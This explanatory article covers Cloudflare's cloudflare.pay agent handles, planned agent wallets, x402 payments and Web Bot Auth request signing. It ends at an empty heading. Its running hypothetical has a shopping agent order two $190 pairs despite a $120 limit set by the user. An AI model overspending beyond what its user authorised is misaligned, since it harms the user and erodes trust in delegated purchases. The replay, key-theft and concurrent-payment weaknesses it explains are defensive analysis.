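# Cloudflare's ID for AI shopping agents and the rival ways to verify them

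## What a merchant can learn about an AI agent that visits its site

On 4 August 2026, Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors and protects the sites from attack, announced cloudflare.pay. This is a lasting web address, tied to a Cloudflare account, that the account's owner can extend to AI agents so that a seller can tell whom an agent acts for. At launch, people could only reserve names. Cloudflare promised the identity functions and an accompanying wallet for later.

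An AI shopping agent is software that uses an AI model to search, compare and buy on someone's behalf. A crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot fetches and indexes pages for the company that owns it, whereas an agent told to book a cheap flight to New York works for whoever gave the order. Lee drew this distinction in *The age of agents*, a Cloudflare post from August 2025. The shop often sees only the agent, not the customer behind it. Papper wrote in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that a merchant today "may know little" about a visiting agent as a user. Cloudflare, the card networks Visa and Mastercard, and others disagree about what an agent should have to prove to a shop and who should vouch for it.

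### One purchase and the parties to it

Suppose a runner asks an agent to find size 43 trail shoes for no more than $120. The runner is the user, and the company that runs the agent is the operator. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare's position paper, *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), gives Muse from Meta and dots from OpenAI as examples of agent services.

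The agent usually controls a browser on a server that its operator owns or rents, rather than running on the runner's laptop. Each request goes from that server to a network company such as Cloudflare, which filters it and passes it on to the merchant. The agent reads the product pages, picks a pair of shoes, fills in the delivery address and pays. A payment provider, here a card network together with the runner's and merchant's banks, moves the money, and the merchant ships the shoes.

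The runner's own device never contacted the shop. Because the shop is shipping a parcel, it at least has the name and address that the agent typed. A publisher selling the same agent one article, or a company selling it weather data, might not have a name or an address.

Before agents, shops dealt with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a visitor's internet address behind their own. A shop that disliked this could refuse the connection and ask the visitor to turn the VPN off. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argues that refusal stops working once most traffic comes from agents. Cloudflare doesn't say when that will happen, and it sells tools for the problem it describes. Its paper also waits until near the end to discuss agents that run on the user's own machine, where the shop still sees the user's own connection.

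### Four questions inside "identity"

People use the word "identity" for at least four things that a merchant might want to know about the agent buying the shoes:

1. Which software is this?
2. Who operates it?
3. Whom does it act for?
4. What did that person permit?

A merchant can learn which company operates an AI agent without learning which customer is running it. For example, an agent may cryptographically sign each request, and the signature may match a key that OpenAI has published. Castle, which sells bot detection, has analyzed a request of this kind, and the signature establishes that OpenAI's service sent it. The signature doesn't identify the customer, because other customers of the same service can send requests signed with the same key.

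A merchant may also know who operates a browser without knowing which program is controlling it. Some companies rent remote browsers to anyone who builds an agent, and in the programme that Lee describes, the browser platform signs the requests. A merchant therefore can't tell from the signature of Browserbase, one such company, which customer's program is shopping. Cloudflare has had the same problem with its own rented browser service, which it does not count as a "verified" bot. It does count a tool for scanning web addresses that runs on that service, because one known owner directs the tool and gives it its own signature.

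If the agent logs in to the runner's existing account at the shop, the merchant has a name, an order history and perhaps a saved card, so it has good reason to think it knows whom the agent acts for. But if the agent then orders two pairs at $190 each, nothing in the login shows that the runner wanted one pair for at most $120. A cloudflare.pay name on its own would leave the same gap. An address such as research.example.cloudflare.pay, Papper's example, points to the organisation behind an agent but doesn't show what that organisation allowed. With a signed record of the runner's instructions, a shop could check the price limit but still not know which program filled the basket.

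How much this information matters depends on what the merchant sells and could lose. A publisher that charges a cent per article can sell to anyone. A shop that offers a discount on first orders needs to know whether it has served the customer before, and agents make that harder to tell. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (2026) points out that free trials, sign-up credits and referral bonuses all assume one human per account, while one person can start dozens of agents. If the runner complains about the $380 order, the shop will also want evidence that the runner permitted it, which neither the operator's signature nor the login provides.

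### How sites recognised visitors before agents

According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), an ordinary web request carries no proof of who sent it, but visitors reveal many partial clues, and sites have built their defences on those clues.

The simplest clue is the User-Agent header, a line of text that browsers send and in which a crawler that identifies itself honestly gives a name such as "MyBotCrawler/1.1". Anyone can write anything there, so Cloudflare has historically checked the sender's internet (IP) address as well. The header is even less useful for identifying shopping agents. In the OpenAI request that Castle reproduced, it begins with "Mozilla/5.0", as it does in requests from ordinary browsers.

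An IP address identifies a search engine reasonably well if the engine crawls from a fixed, published range. But Cloudflare acknowledges that several services may share a range and that ranges change. DataDome, which also sells bot detection, adds that a bot on rented cloud servers does not control its addresses and that an agent inside a user's browser can connect from any address.

Sites also use IP addresses to limit how many requests a client can make. In Cloudflare's example, a server allows each client ten requests a second, but might allow a hundred from an address that appears to be a VPN shared by many people. Shopping agents raise the same problem because many shoppers may arrive from a few of an operator's addresses, so a block aimed at one abuser also blocks everyone else who shares the address. Rijo reports that in November 2026 Cloudflare gave its customers a control that acts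 on a single account behind a shared agent. This eases the problem where the control is available.

A browser fingerprint is a combination of small technical details, such as the way a browser sets up its encrypted connection, that helps to single out a device. Sites use fingerprints to recognise returning visitors who have not logged in, and advertisers can use them to follow people around the web. Gradient, an investor in companies that build browser agents, observes that the method assumes one device equals one person. That assumption fails when the browser runs on an operator's servers, because many users may share near-identical browsers and one user may get a fresh browser every time. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe Kitesurf, a browser for agents that starts up for a single request and disappears after it, leaving little for a shop to recognise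 on a later visit.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask a visitor to pick out traffic lights, test whether a human is present, but a shoe shop would gladly sell to a runner's agent and would rather keep out a human with a stolen card. A puzzle solved on arrival also doesn't show who is paying, because a person may browse a store and then hand the checkout to an automated assistant, as Lee and Elmore describe in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*. Cloudflare addresses this with Precursor, a script that analyses behaviour such as cursor movement throughout a visit. In one 24-hour period it logged 206 million evaluations across 73,438 domains on Cloudflare's network. Analysing the whole visit can reveal that an agent has taken over from a person, but not whose agent it is.

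The customer account is the strongest of the older methods, because a login and its purchase history point to a particular person. Galilee and colleagues note that many sites already identify their visitors this way. But the account has to exist first, and Papper describes agents that get stuck at sign-up pages meant for people and hand the task back to their users. If the user gives the agent a password, the merchant sees a login from a data centre and cannot easily tell whether it came from the customer, the agent or a thief. Some sites treat logins from two distant places in quick succession as a sign of a stolen password. Gradient points out that agents can trigger this check even when no password has been stolen, since their servers may span several continents.

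### Signatures and payments

The newer schemes replace clues with signatures. An agent's operator generates a secret key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it publishes. The operator's software uses the secret key to compute a signature, a long number that fits only one message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and in practice nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key. Changing even one character in a signed part of the message makes the check fail.

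Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing web requests so that a site can check which key was used. According to Cloudflare, OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare itself were signing requests from their platforms by April 2026. A signature proves only that the sender has the key. The merchant has to take someone's word for whose key it is and what its owner is answerable for, and the rival schemes differ on this point.

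Payment is separate from recognition, and the payment method affects what happens when a buyer complains. If the order was paid for by card, the runner can tell the bank that issued the card that the $380 order was unauthorised. If the bank upholds the dispute, it reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback, and the money normally comes out of the merchant's account even though the shoes may already have shipped. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence, such as a delivery record or proof that the cardholder approved the order, but proof of approval is hard to find when the cardholder never visited the site. Cloudflare says disputed orders are among the costs that now fall on websites.

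A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Cloudflare's tools for charging agents will use USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin, as Grigera Naón reported in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*, describes a plan in which the user funds a wallet by bank transfer, the money is converted to stablecoins, and the agent spends them with the user's permission. A plain stablecoin transfer has no card issuer who could order a chargeback, so a buyer who wants a refund generally depends on the seller, which suits merchants better than buyers.

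x402 is an open protocol for attaching a payment to a web request. It takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", one of the numbered replies that a web server can give. An agent asks for a page, the server answers with code 402 and a price, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. Nobody opens an account or types in a card number, and the price can be a fraction of a cent, far below what a card payment could sensibly carry. A body under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now looks after the protocol; Search Engine Journal lists Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe among its members.

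If a company lets agents try its data service for a few cents each without signing up, it may have no record of which firms tried it. Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, told Roberts that developers and AI companies buying data would probably lead this market, with ordinary consumers following later. For some time yet, a merchant selling shoes is more likely to be visited by an agent that pays by card.

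### How much of the traffic comes from agents

The figures usually cited in discussions of shopping agents cover bots of every kind. Roberts reported that Cohen put bots at around 57% of web traffic when cloudflare.pay launched. According to Search Engine Journal, Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics site, put them at 60.6% of requests for web pages in the seven days to 10 August 2026. Cohen may simply have been quoting an older figure. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had given 57.5% in early June, Tech Times reported in *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026).

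Both numbers include search crawlers and security scanners as well as agents, so they give only an upper limit on agent traffic. Radar's number is a share of requests for HTML pages, not of all internet traffic. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* lists app usage, streaming, gaming and email among the traffic that Radar's number leaves out.

Cloudflare said at a press briefing on 27 August that bots made about 60% of requests for web pages and that traffic from AI agents had grown by about 1,700% in a year, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*. On 30 September, Cloudflare wrote in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that "more than half" of traffic to sites on its network was automated, with agents the fastest-growing part.

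Growth of 1,700% means eighteen times as much traffic, but without a starting figure it doesn't show how much traffic there is. The closest figure to a starting point is a 2025 average. AI bots made 4.2% of requests for web pages that year, according to VPN Central's account of Cloudflare's data, but that count covers all AI bots, not just agents acting for shoppers. Cloudflare predicted in a November paper that agent traffic "may eclipse traditional human browsing" in the near future. Rijo notes that the paper doesn't give agents' current share of traffic.

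## What Cloudflare announced and what works so far

In August, Cloudflare announced cloudflare.pay, which opened only for reservations, and a linked product, Cloudflare Wallets, which will hold money for an account and its agents to spend.

### Names for accounts and agents

Cloudflare calls a reserved name a handle. A firm that reserves "example" gets the web address example.cloudflare.pay and will later be able to extend it to particular agents. In Papper's example, a research agent could use research.example.cloudflare.pay. Cloudflare runs cloudflare.pay, the firm holds "example" within it, and "research" is one of the firm's agents. If the firm also had an agent that bought weather data, it might name that agent weather.example.cloudflare.pay, and a merchant that dealt with both could see that they belonged to the same account.

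Papper compares this to the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into the numerical address of a server. Cloudflare wants a handle to stand for a public key in much the same way. Agents can already register a key through Web Bot Auth, but a key is a long string of characters that nobody at a shop would recognise. A name is easier to remember and to look for in a list of recent visitors.

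The name alone proves nothing, because any program can write "research.example.cloudflare.pay" into a request. A merchant would have to check a signature made with the agent's secret key, and would also need a reliable record that the key belongs to that name. Papper doesn't describe how a merchant would find that record. He writes that Cloudflare will seek to adopt the formats that develop through the x402 Foundation, which looks after the x402 payment protocol, rather than define its own verification system or format for identity information.

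It is also unclear which agents could carry a name. In its press release, Cloudflare offers the ID to "AI agents deployed on Cloudflare", which suggests agents that run on its own servers. Roberts describes a broader identity that any user can assign to various agents. If the runner buying trail shoes uses an agent hosted by an operator such as OpenAI, that operator would probably have to let its customers attach an outside name. Cloudflare did not announce any such arrangement.

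### Whether an agent has to show its name

Papper says agents will be free to declare their identity or not, and each business will decide whether to favour agents it can identify. Merchants will also be able to "enforce identification requirements". A data company could therefore serve identified agents first, or turn all others away. If it turned them away, an agent that stayed anonymous would have to buy somewhere else.

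Withholding the name may be a disadvantage even where a merchant doesn't require it. Papper expects sites to treat unidentified agents much as they treat visitors who use VPNs, who are not automatically suspect but "need to prove themselves more". Cloudflare already sells checks for such visitors, including Turnstile, its replacement for CAPTCHA puzzles. But Turnstile is designed to detect bots, and even an honest shopping agent is a bot. Papper doesn't explain how an unnamed agent would prove itself.

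### How permanent a handle is

The word "permanent" comes from Roberts. Cloudflare itself prefers "stable" and "persistent", and its rules explain why the stronger word doesn't quite fit.

Cloudflare (2026) set out those rules in documentation dated 19 August. Anyone with a Cloudflare account could reserve one handle per account for free, and each name went to whoever asked first. Owners could not change a handle, release it or move it to another account themselves, even if their company had rebranded. They could only write to customer support. Cloudflare could reject or reclaim a reservation "for any reason".

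So the owner was bound to the handle permanently, but Cloudflare was not. The owner of an ordinary domain name, by contrast, can sell it, let it lapse or move it to another registrar, a company that sells and manages domain names.

A data company might sell to example.cloudflare.pay for a year without trouble and then give it generous credit. If the buyer moves its agents to a different Cloudflare account, it can't take the handle along, and the data company won't recognize it. The same happens if Cloudflare reclaims the handle. It would be worse for the data company if Cloudflare then gave the handle to somebody else, who would seem to have a year of good payments behind them. The August rules don't cover whether Cloudflare can reissue a reclaimed handle.

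A fixed handle helps merchants by making it a little harder for a badly behaved customer to drop one name and pick another, though it's still possible because the limit is one handle per account, not per person. Cloudflare also needs some power to take names back, because people had already complained that strangers had reserved their company names. But it could have kept that power and still listed the grounds for using it. These rules covered reservations, and Cloudflare may write different ones once agents begin to use the names.

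### What a merchant learns from the name

Cloudflare promised in its press release that a business receiving a request from an agent would see "exactly who authorized it". By August, it had built much less. According to its documentation, reserving a handle publishes a page at HANDLE.cloudflare.pay that shows "only the handle". A merchant can see from the page that somebody has reserved the handle, but the page gives no legal name, country or contact address.

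The comparison is a little unfair, because the promise was about the finished service and the page belongs to the reservation stage. Cloudflare could add verified details later, but it had not said that it would, and Roberts reports that users will be able to remain pseudonymous. An owner could do this by telling the agent not to show its name, or presumably by reserving a made-up handle, since Cloudflare did not ask people to prove any connection with the names they took.

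A made-up name would still be useful to a merchant. If trailrunner77.cloudflare.pay has already had a free week of weather data, the provider can refuse it a second one without knowing who trailrunner77 is. But the provider will need a real person or company to pursue if trailrunner77 runs up a bill and disappears, and only Cloudflare knows which account the handle belongs to. Cloudflare doesn't explain in the launch post, the press release or the documentation when it would share that information.

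In the same press release, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, spoke more carefully of "a link to the human or organization that owns them". That is a fair description, since the ID links an agent to an account. How much a merchant can learn about the account's owner depends on what Cloudflare knows and is willing to share.

### The wallets and their limits

Cloudflare plans two kinds of wallet. The Account Wallet belongs to the person or organisation that owns the Cloudflare account. The owner will be able to add and withdraw money and pass some on to agents. This wallet may carry the cloudflare.pay name, and at first it will support only stablecoins.

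Each Virtual Wallet is for an agent, so a firm with five agents could give each its own and keep their spending separate. The agent will operate the wallet with an API key, a secret string of characters that a program sends to show that it may use a service. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data or work from another.) The key doesn't prove which program is using it, so a thief who copied it could presumably spend as the agent, up to any limits the owner had set.

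The owner will be able to set three limits:

- an allowance, which caps the total
- a list of approved merchants
- a maximum size for a single payment

Suppose the runner funds a Virtual Wallet, approves three shoe shops that accept stablecoins, and sets both the allowance and the maximum payment at $120. If the agent orders two pairs at $190 each, the payment fails. But if it orders one pair in size 41 instead of 43, or a $110 jacket from the same shop, the payment goes through. The limits restrict how much the agent spends and where, not what it buys. Papper describes them as controls for the account's owner and doesn't mention showing them to the merchant, so a shop probably couldn't use them later as evidence of what the runner wanted.

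Papper thinks the limits make it reasonable to leave an agent alone with money. An owner will worry less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000, and $10 is plenty to try services that cost a few cents each. Papper also suggests that an employer could give each employee $100 a week for running AI models. An employee who reached the limit could ask an authorised person to override it, and a person could also review unexpectedly fast spending.

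*Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402*, an article on InfoQ, a news site for software developers, criticises the design because each limit applies to one payment at a time. The three limits can't express rules that depend on what the agent did earlier, such as paying only suppliers it has already checked against a catalogue, or never paying two suppliers for the same thing within an hour. InfoQ's other example, approval before a first purchase from a new merchant, is less convincing because the approved list already does something similar, since the agent can't pay a new merchant until the owner adds it. InfoQ notes that other providers of agent wallets also offer simple limits and leave more complicated rules to whoever builds the agent.

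Its more serious point concerns simultaneous payments. Suppose an agent with a $10 allowance tries to buy five reports at $4 each. If it buys them one after another, the first two purchases go through for $8, and the wallet rejects the third because only $2 is left.

But agents often do several things at once. If all five requests arrive together, the wallet may check each against the full $10 before subtracting any of the others. All five $4 payments would then pass, and the agent would spend $20, twice its allowance. A $5 maximum per payment wouldn't prevent this, nor would the approved list if the seller is on it.

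The standard fix for this common software problem is for the wallet to set the money aside when it approves a payment, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card, so that the next check counts only what is left. The first two requests would then pass and the other three would fail, whatever the timing. The loss would also be smaller if the Virtual Wallet held its own $10 and could not draw on the owner's main balance, because the money would run out after two payments. Papper mentions a "one-time injection of funds" into a wallet, which hints at separate balances. But as InfoQ pointed out, Cloudflare had not published how the allowance behaves when payments coincide, and until it does, an owner can't be sure that spending will stay within a $10 limit.

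### What Cloudflare left open at launch

In the August press release, Cloudflare promised full wallet access "in the coming months", which covered moving money in and out and issuing Virtual Wallets to agents. It gave no separate date for extending names to agents. Cloudflare warned in the documentation that reserving a handle does not guarantee access to a wallet, and it said the wallets are for "eligible" accounts without listing the conditions.

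*Cloudflare Launches Stablecoin Wallets for AI Agents, Opens cloudflare.pay Handles*, a report on the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant, listed details that Cloudflare had not disclosed. Cloudflare had not said which stablecoins the wallets would hold or which blockchains (the shared ledgers that record stablecoin transfers) they would use. It had not disclosed its fees or named any launch customers or partners for converting bank money into stablecoins. It also had not said whether it would hold customers' money itself or leave that to another company.

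Custody also matters for identity, because companies that hold or convert other people's money generally have to check who those people are. If Cloudflare or a partner carries out such checks, a funded wallet could mean that somebody has verified the person behind it, which a reserved handle does not. Papper also says eligible users will be able to fund their wallets with stablecoins they already own, but it isn't clear what checks they would face.

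### The position in December 2026

Cloudflare has made more visible progress on the seller's side. On 1 July, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) presented a service that lets Cloudflare's customers charge for web pages, datasets, APIs and tools that AI models can call. Cloudflare's network quotes the price and checks the payment, so the seller's server doesn't have to process thousands of tiny payments.

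At first, sellers could only join a waitlist. On 30 September, the gateway entered a closed beta, a trial for selected customers. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names three early users: Ceramic.ai, Stocktwits and Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, through which customers reach AI models. US-based sellers could apply to join. Grigera Naón reports that the payments settle on Base, the blockchain of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Rohin Lohe, the product manager, told Grigera Naón that Cloudflare planned to make the gateway widely available by early 2027.

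Grigera Naón also writes about cloudflare.pay as though agents could already use it to identify themselves and pay from a wallet. Cloudflare's pages don't support this. Cloudflare (2026) still offered only reservations in a version of its documentation dated 27 August. On 22 November, Cloudflare's list of its posts about payments described Wallets in the future tense, and the newest entry was the September post about the gateway. There is no sign that wallets or names for agents had opened by early December.

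| Part of the plan | 4 August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving a handle | Open | Open |
| Names for single agents | Promised, no date | No sign of opening |
| Account and Virtual Wallets | Promised "in the coming months" | No sign of opening |
| Monetization Gateway | Waitlist | Closed beta in the United States |

If the names are still closed, sellers in the beta are charging agents without using the names. They can do so because x402 requires only a valid payment, which a buyer can make from another company's wallet. A seller charging a few cents per request for stock-market data may be content with that. The beta therefore tests whether agents will pay for such things, but not whether merchants want to know who sent the agents.

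According to Rijo, the control that Cloudflare released in November for single accounts behind a shared agent is a separate tool that relies on a scrambled identifier called a "Hashed User ID". A new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking the question of agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards.

### Developers first, shoppers later

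Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's strategy chief, expects ordinary consumers only in a second wave. She told Roberts this is partly because making many small purchases is a nuisance for people but not for software. News sites and data companies sell subscriptions because nobody wants to approve a hundred payments of two cents, but an agent can easily make them.

The products fit the first group much better. Papper's post is mostly about agents that try out APIs, and Cloudflare says in the press release that agents will spend from Virtual Wallets on "online resources". Existing x402 payments are also tiny. The Defiant cites a tracker called Agent Economy, which had counted 160.6 million of them by August, worth $41.2 million in all, or about 26 cents each. A $120 pair of shoes would cost more than 450 times that average. The count includes tests and repeated calls by the same software.

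A developer who already has a Cloudflare account could reserve a handle in August and wait. Few people will do everything the runner would have to do to avoid a checkout page. The runner would need to open an account with a company that mainly serves people who run websites, convert dollars into stablecoins, and find a shoe shop that accepts them. The runner would also give up the right to dispute a card payment.

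Cohen told Roberts that widespread consumer use depends on Cloudflare and others building shopping agents that are easy to use. In the week before Cloudflare's announcement, a competitor, the cryptocurrency payments company MoonPay, introduced PayBox, a wallet for nontechnical users of Claude or OpenAI's products. By the end of August, MoonPay had also built its wallet and payment tool into Grok, the chatbot on X.

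## How an agent signs its requests

Cloudflare intends a cloudflare.pay name to be a readable label for the key pair an agent uses with Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing web requests. How much a merchant can trust the name therefore depends on how much it can trust the signature.

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing selected parts of a web request. The IETF published the method in February 2024 as RFC 9421, one of its numbered standards documents. RFC 9421 leaves open which parts to sign and how the recipient finds the key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), which is still a draft, dated 1 September, specifies both for bots and agents. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare and Sandor Major at Google.

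### Publishing the key

The operator of the agent looking for the runner's trail shoes first generates a key pair and keeps the secret key on its servers. It then puts the public key in a directory, a small file on its website at the fixed path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. Because the path never changes, a shop that has never dealt with the operator can find the file once it knows the domain. Meunier and Major wanted shops and operators to need no prior arrangement, which rules out giving every shop its own password.

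The shop fetches the file over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file comes from that domain. Nothing else ties the key to the operator, so whoever controls operator.example decides which keys sign for it.

### One signed request

Suppose the agent asks for a page of size 43 trail shoes at noon UTC on 5 December 2026. With invented names and shortened keys, the request might look like this:

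```
GET /trail-shoes?size=43 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000;
    expires=1796472060;
    keyid="Xk3v...";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:b7Qe...:
```

In a real request, Signature-Input takes up a single line.

| Part of the request | Meaning |
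|---|---|
| `GET /trail-shoes?size=43` | The page the agent wants. GET is the method for reading a page; an order would normally use POST |
| `Host` | The shop's domain, which RFC 9421 calls the authority |
| `Signature-Agent` | The site whose directory lists the agent's public key |
| `sig1` | A label that links the three signature headers, since one request can carry several signatures |
| The list in brackets | The parts that the agent signed |
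| `created`, `expires` | The start and end of the signature's life, in seconds since the beginning of 1970; here they are a minute apart |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint computed from the public key, which picks out the right key in the directory |
| `tag` | The purpose of the signature |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

The operator's software writes out a short text with one line for each signed part of the request and a last line that repeats the contents of Signature-Input. It then signs that text with the secret key. Because the last line includes the times, someone who copies the request can't give it a later expiry.

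Meunier and Major require the agent to sign only the shop's domain (or the full address of the page) and the Signature-Agent entry. The agent in the example also signs the method and the path. The path stops at the question mark, so someone could change `size=43` to `size=41` along the way without breaking the signature. The agent could prevent this by signing the size as well.

### What the merchant's side does with it

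The shop can check the signature itself or leave the job to the network company in front of it, which can keep one copy of each key for many sites. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, list the checks that Cloudflare runs on agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. Leaving out what is special to payments, and adding Meunier and Major's rules, the verifier does roughly this:

1. It reads the three signature headers. If they are malformed, it can refuse the request with an error.
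2. It checks the tag and can ignore signatures made for other purposes.
3. It looks for a stored key that has this fingerprint and came from this Signature-Agent address. If it has none, it can fetch the directory.
4. It checks that the current time falls between `created` and `expires`.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request that arrived and tests the signature with the public key.

In the third step, Meunier and Major require verifiers to look up the address and the key together, because looking up keys by fingerprint alone would allow impersonation. A fraudster could publish a key at fraud.example and visit the shop once, so that the verifier stores the key. The fraudster could then sign another request with the same key but name operator.example as its source. A verifier that checked only the fingerprint would find the stored key, accept the signature and attribute the request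 to the operator. The operator couldn't detect this, because the verifier wouldn't have consulted its directory.

In the August version of the draft, Meunier and Major advise verifiers to distinguish three results. A request is verified if everything matches and invalid if a check fails. It is unverified if the verifier couldn't decide, perhaps because the operator's directory was offline. The shop then decides how to handle each result. It might let verified requests from operator.example through, block invalid ones and send unverified ones to its usual bot checks.

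### Where a cloudflare.pay name would fit

Papper describes a plan to give an agent's key pair a readable name but specifies very little else about how names and signatures will connect, so any further detail is inference.

Cloudflare has not said that handles will have key directories. If they do, the simplest arrangement would be to replace `https://operator.example` in the Signature-Agent header with `https://research.example.cloudflare.pay`, and the shop would fetch the key directory from there. This would suit Web Bot Auth, because a verifier already identifies an agent by a web address. The shop could record the handle and limit or block requests that use it.

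The arrangement would also require a merchant to trust Cloudflare to list the right key. An operator controls its own domain, but Cloudflare controls cloudflare.pay and could decide which key appears under research.example.

If the agent runs on an outside operator's servers, the operator probably signs with its own key. Web Bot Auth allows this because a request can carry two signatures. In an example from Meunier and Major's August version, a user's agent signs a request and a remote browser adds a second signature that covers the first. The cloudflare.pay name could go with the first signature and the operator's domain with the second. The shop would learn that the browser had forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

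Under the August version, operators must not tie a signing key to a specific human being; the key should stand for a role, a company or a piece of software. The September version keeps a section headed "No Human Correlation". A firm's research agent would comply easily, but the rule fits awkwardly with names for individuals, since a key under trailrunner77.cloudflare.pay would belong to one runner's account. Papper doesn't discuss whether a pseudonym would satisfy the rule.

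### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that somebody with a key published at operator.example signed those parts of the request and that those parts have not changed since. According to Meunier and Major, the shop learns nothing about who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

The header gives the operator's domain, but that doesn't tell the shop who runs the agent. A fraudster can register honest-shopping-agent.example, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. A merchant will recognise OpenAI's domain, but it has no reason to trust one that somebody registered last week. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), sets out a format in which operators can describe their agents, but those descriptions need checking too.

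An operator with a bad reputation can also drop its address and start again under a new one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

So the signature protects the shop and the operator from strangers who pose as the operator. The shop still learns nothing about the runner or the $120 limit. A missing signature doesn't prove anything, since most requests from both people and bots are unsigned.

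### Copied requests

Anyone who sees a signed request can send it again. Encryption hides the request from outsiders, but the companies that pass it along may decrypt it, and someone may carelessly save it in a log. Repeating an order could buy the shoes twice, though repeating a request for a product page does little harm.

A copied signature is more useful to a thief if the agent signed very little of the request. If the agent signed only the shop's domain and the Signature-Agent entry, the copy works for any page and any kind of request at that shop until it expires, but not at other shops.

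The contents of an order usually travel in the body of the request, which a Web Bot Auth signature doesn't cover unless the agent adds a digest (a fingerprint of the body) and signs that too. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. That is reasonable for crawlers but a poor choice for an agent at a checkout, because without a digest, someone who could alter the request could change the order from one pair of shoes to two and the signature would still pass.

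Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Rijo explains in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026) that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. Such a check relies on a nonce, a random value that the agent uses once and the verifier remembers. The August version of the draft still had agents include a nonce, but the September version leaves this to RFC 9421. Lohe and Allen say that Cloudflare makes an exception for agents registered with Visa or Mastercard, which must send a nonce, and that it rejects any nonce it has recently seen.

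Early on, Patton (2025), who works at Cloudflare, wrote in an email to the IETF's HTTP working group that he and Jonathan Hoyland were concerned that the method might not be strong enough. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy sent over another connection would fail verification. Meunier and Major instead kept signatures separate from the connection, so a signature remains valid when one company receives a request and forwards it to another.

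### Stolen and replaced keys

A thief who steals the secret key can make new signatures. Web Bot Auth gives the operator no way to warn verifiers, so the operator can only remove the key from its directory. Each verifier may keep accepting the key until its stored copy of the directory expires. In Meunier and Major's sample directory, a copy lasts one day (86,400 seconds). If a shop fetched that directory just before the operator removed the key, the thief could impersonate the operator to that shop for almost a day.

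Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only remedy that works faster. But they mainly limit the use of copied signatures, because a thief who has the key can sign again every minute.

Replacing a key on schedule is much easier. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one, switches over and later removes the old one. Shops recognise the operator by its address, so its record with them carries over to the new key. A verifier that identified operators only by their keys would treat the same operator as new after every change.

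### One key for many users

If all of an operator's customers share one key, a shop that blocks one abuser blocks them all, as with a shared IP address. Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, signs its browser traffic with a single service key, although Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for its customers. Separate keys would let shops distinguish the firms that build agents on Amazon's service, but not necessarily the shoppers who use those agents.

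Giving each shopper a key would solve that problem but make shoppers easier to track. If the runner's agent used the same key everywhere, a shoe shop and a pharmacy could compare records and discover that they had the same customer. Meunier and Major's rule against tying keys to people is meant to prevent this. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to limit automated visitors without tying a request to a particular sender.

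### Cloudflare's signed-agents programme

Any operator can sign its requests, but merchants still have to decide which signers to let in. Cloudflare offers them a ready-made list. In August 2025 it added a category called "signed agents" to its public directory of bots, for which Lee gives three conditions:

- End users, rather than a single company, generally direct the agent.
- The platform that the agent runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare validates the signatures.
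- The agent complies with Cloudflare's signed-agent policy.

Operators apply through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, where they choose between the list of signed agents and the older list of verified bots, which is for services that their owners direct, such as search crawlers. The first four signed agents were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the remote browsers Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

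Lee promised Cloudflare's Enterprise customers a setting that would let them allow or block all signed agents as a group. A shop would not have to write a rule for every operator, but allowing the group would admit all of those operators' users, good and bad.

Cloudflare can still score an agent on the list as a bot. It always gives its own signed browser service a bot score of 1, which means it is sure the traffic is automated.

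Web Bot Auth doesn't require operators to register with anyone, but according to Rijo, Cloudflare won't count an operator's traffic as verified until the operator has registered its key directory with Cloudflare. An operator with valid signatures can therefore remain unverified at every shop that relies on Cloudflare's list, and critics object to one company having that much say.

### Who signs in late 2026

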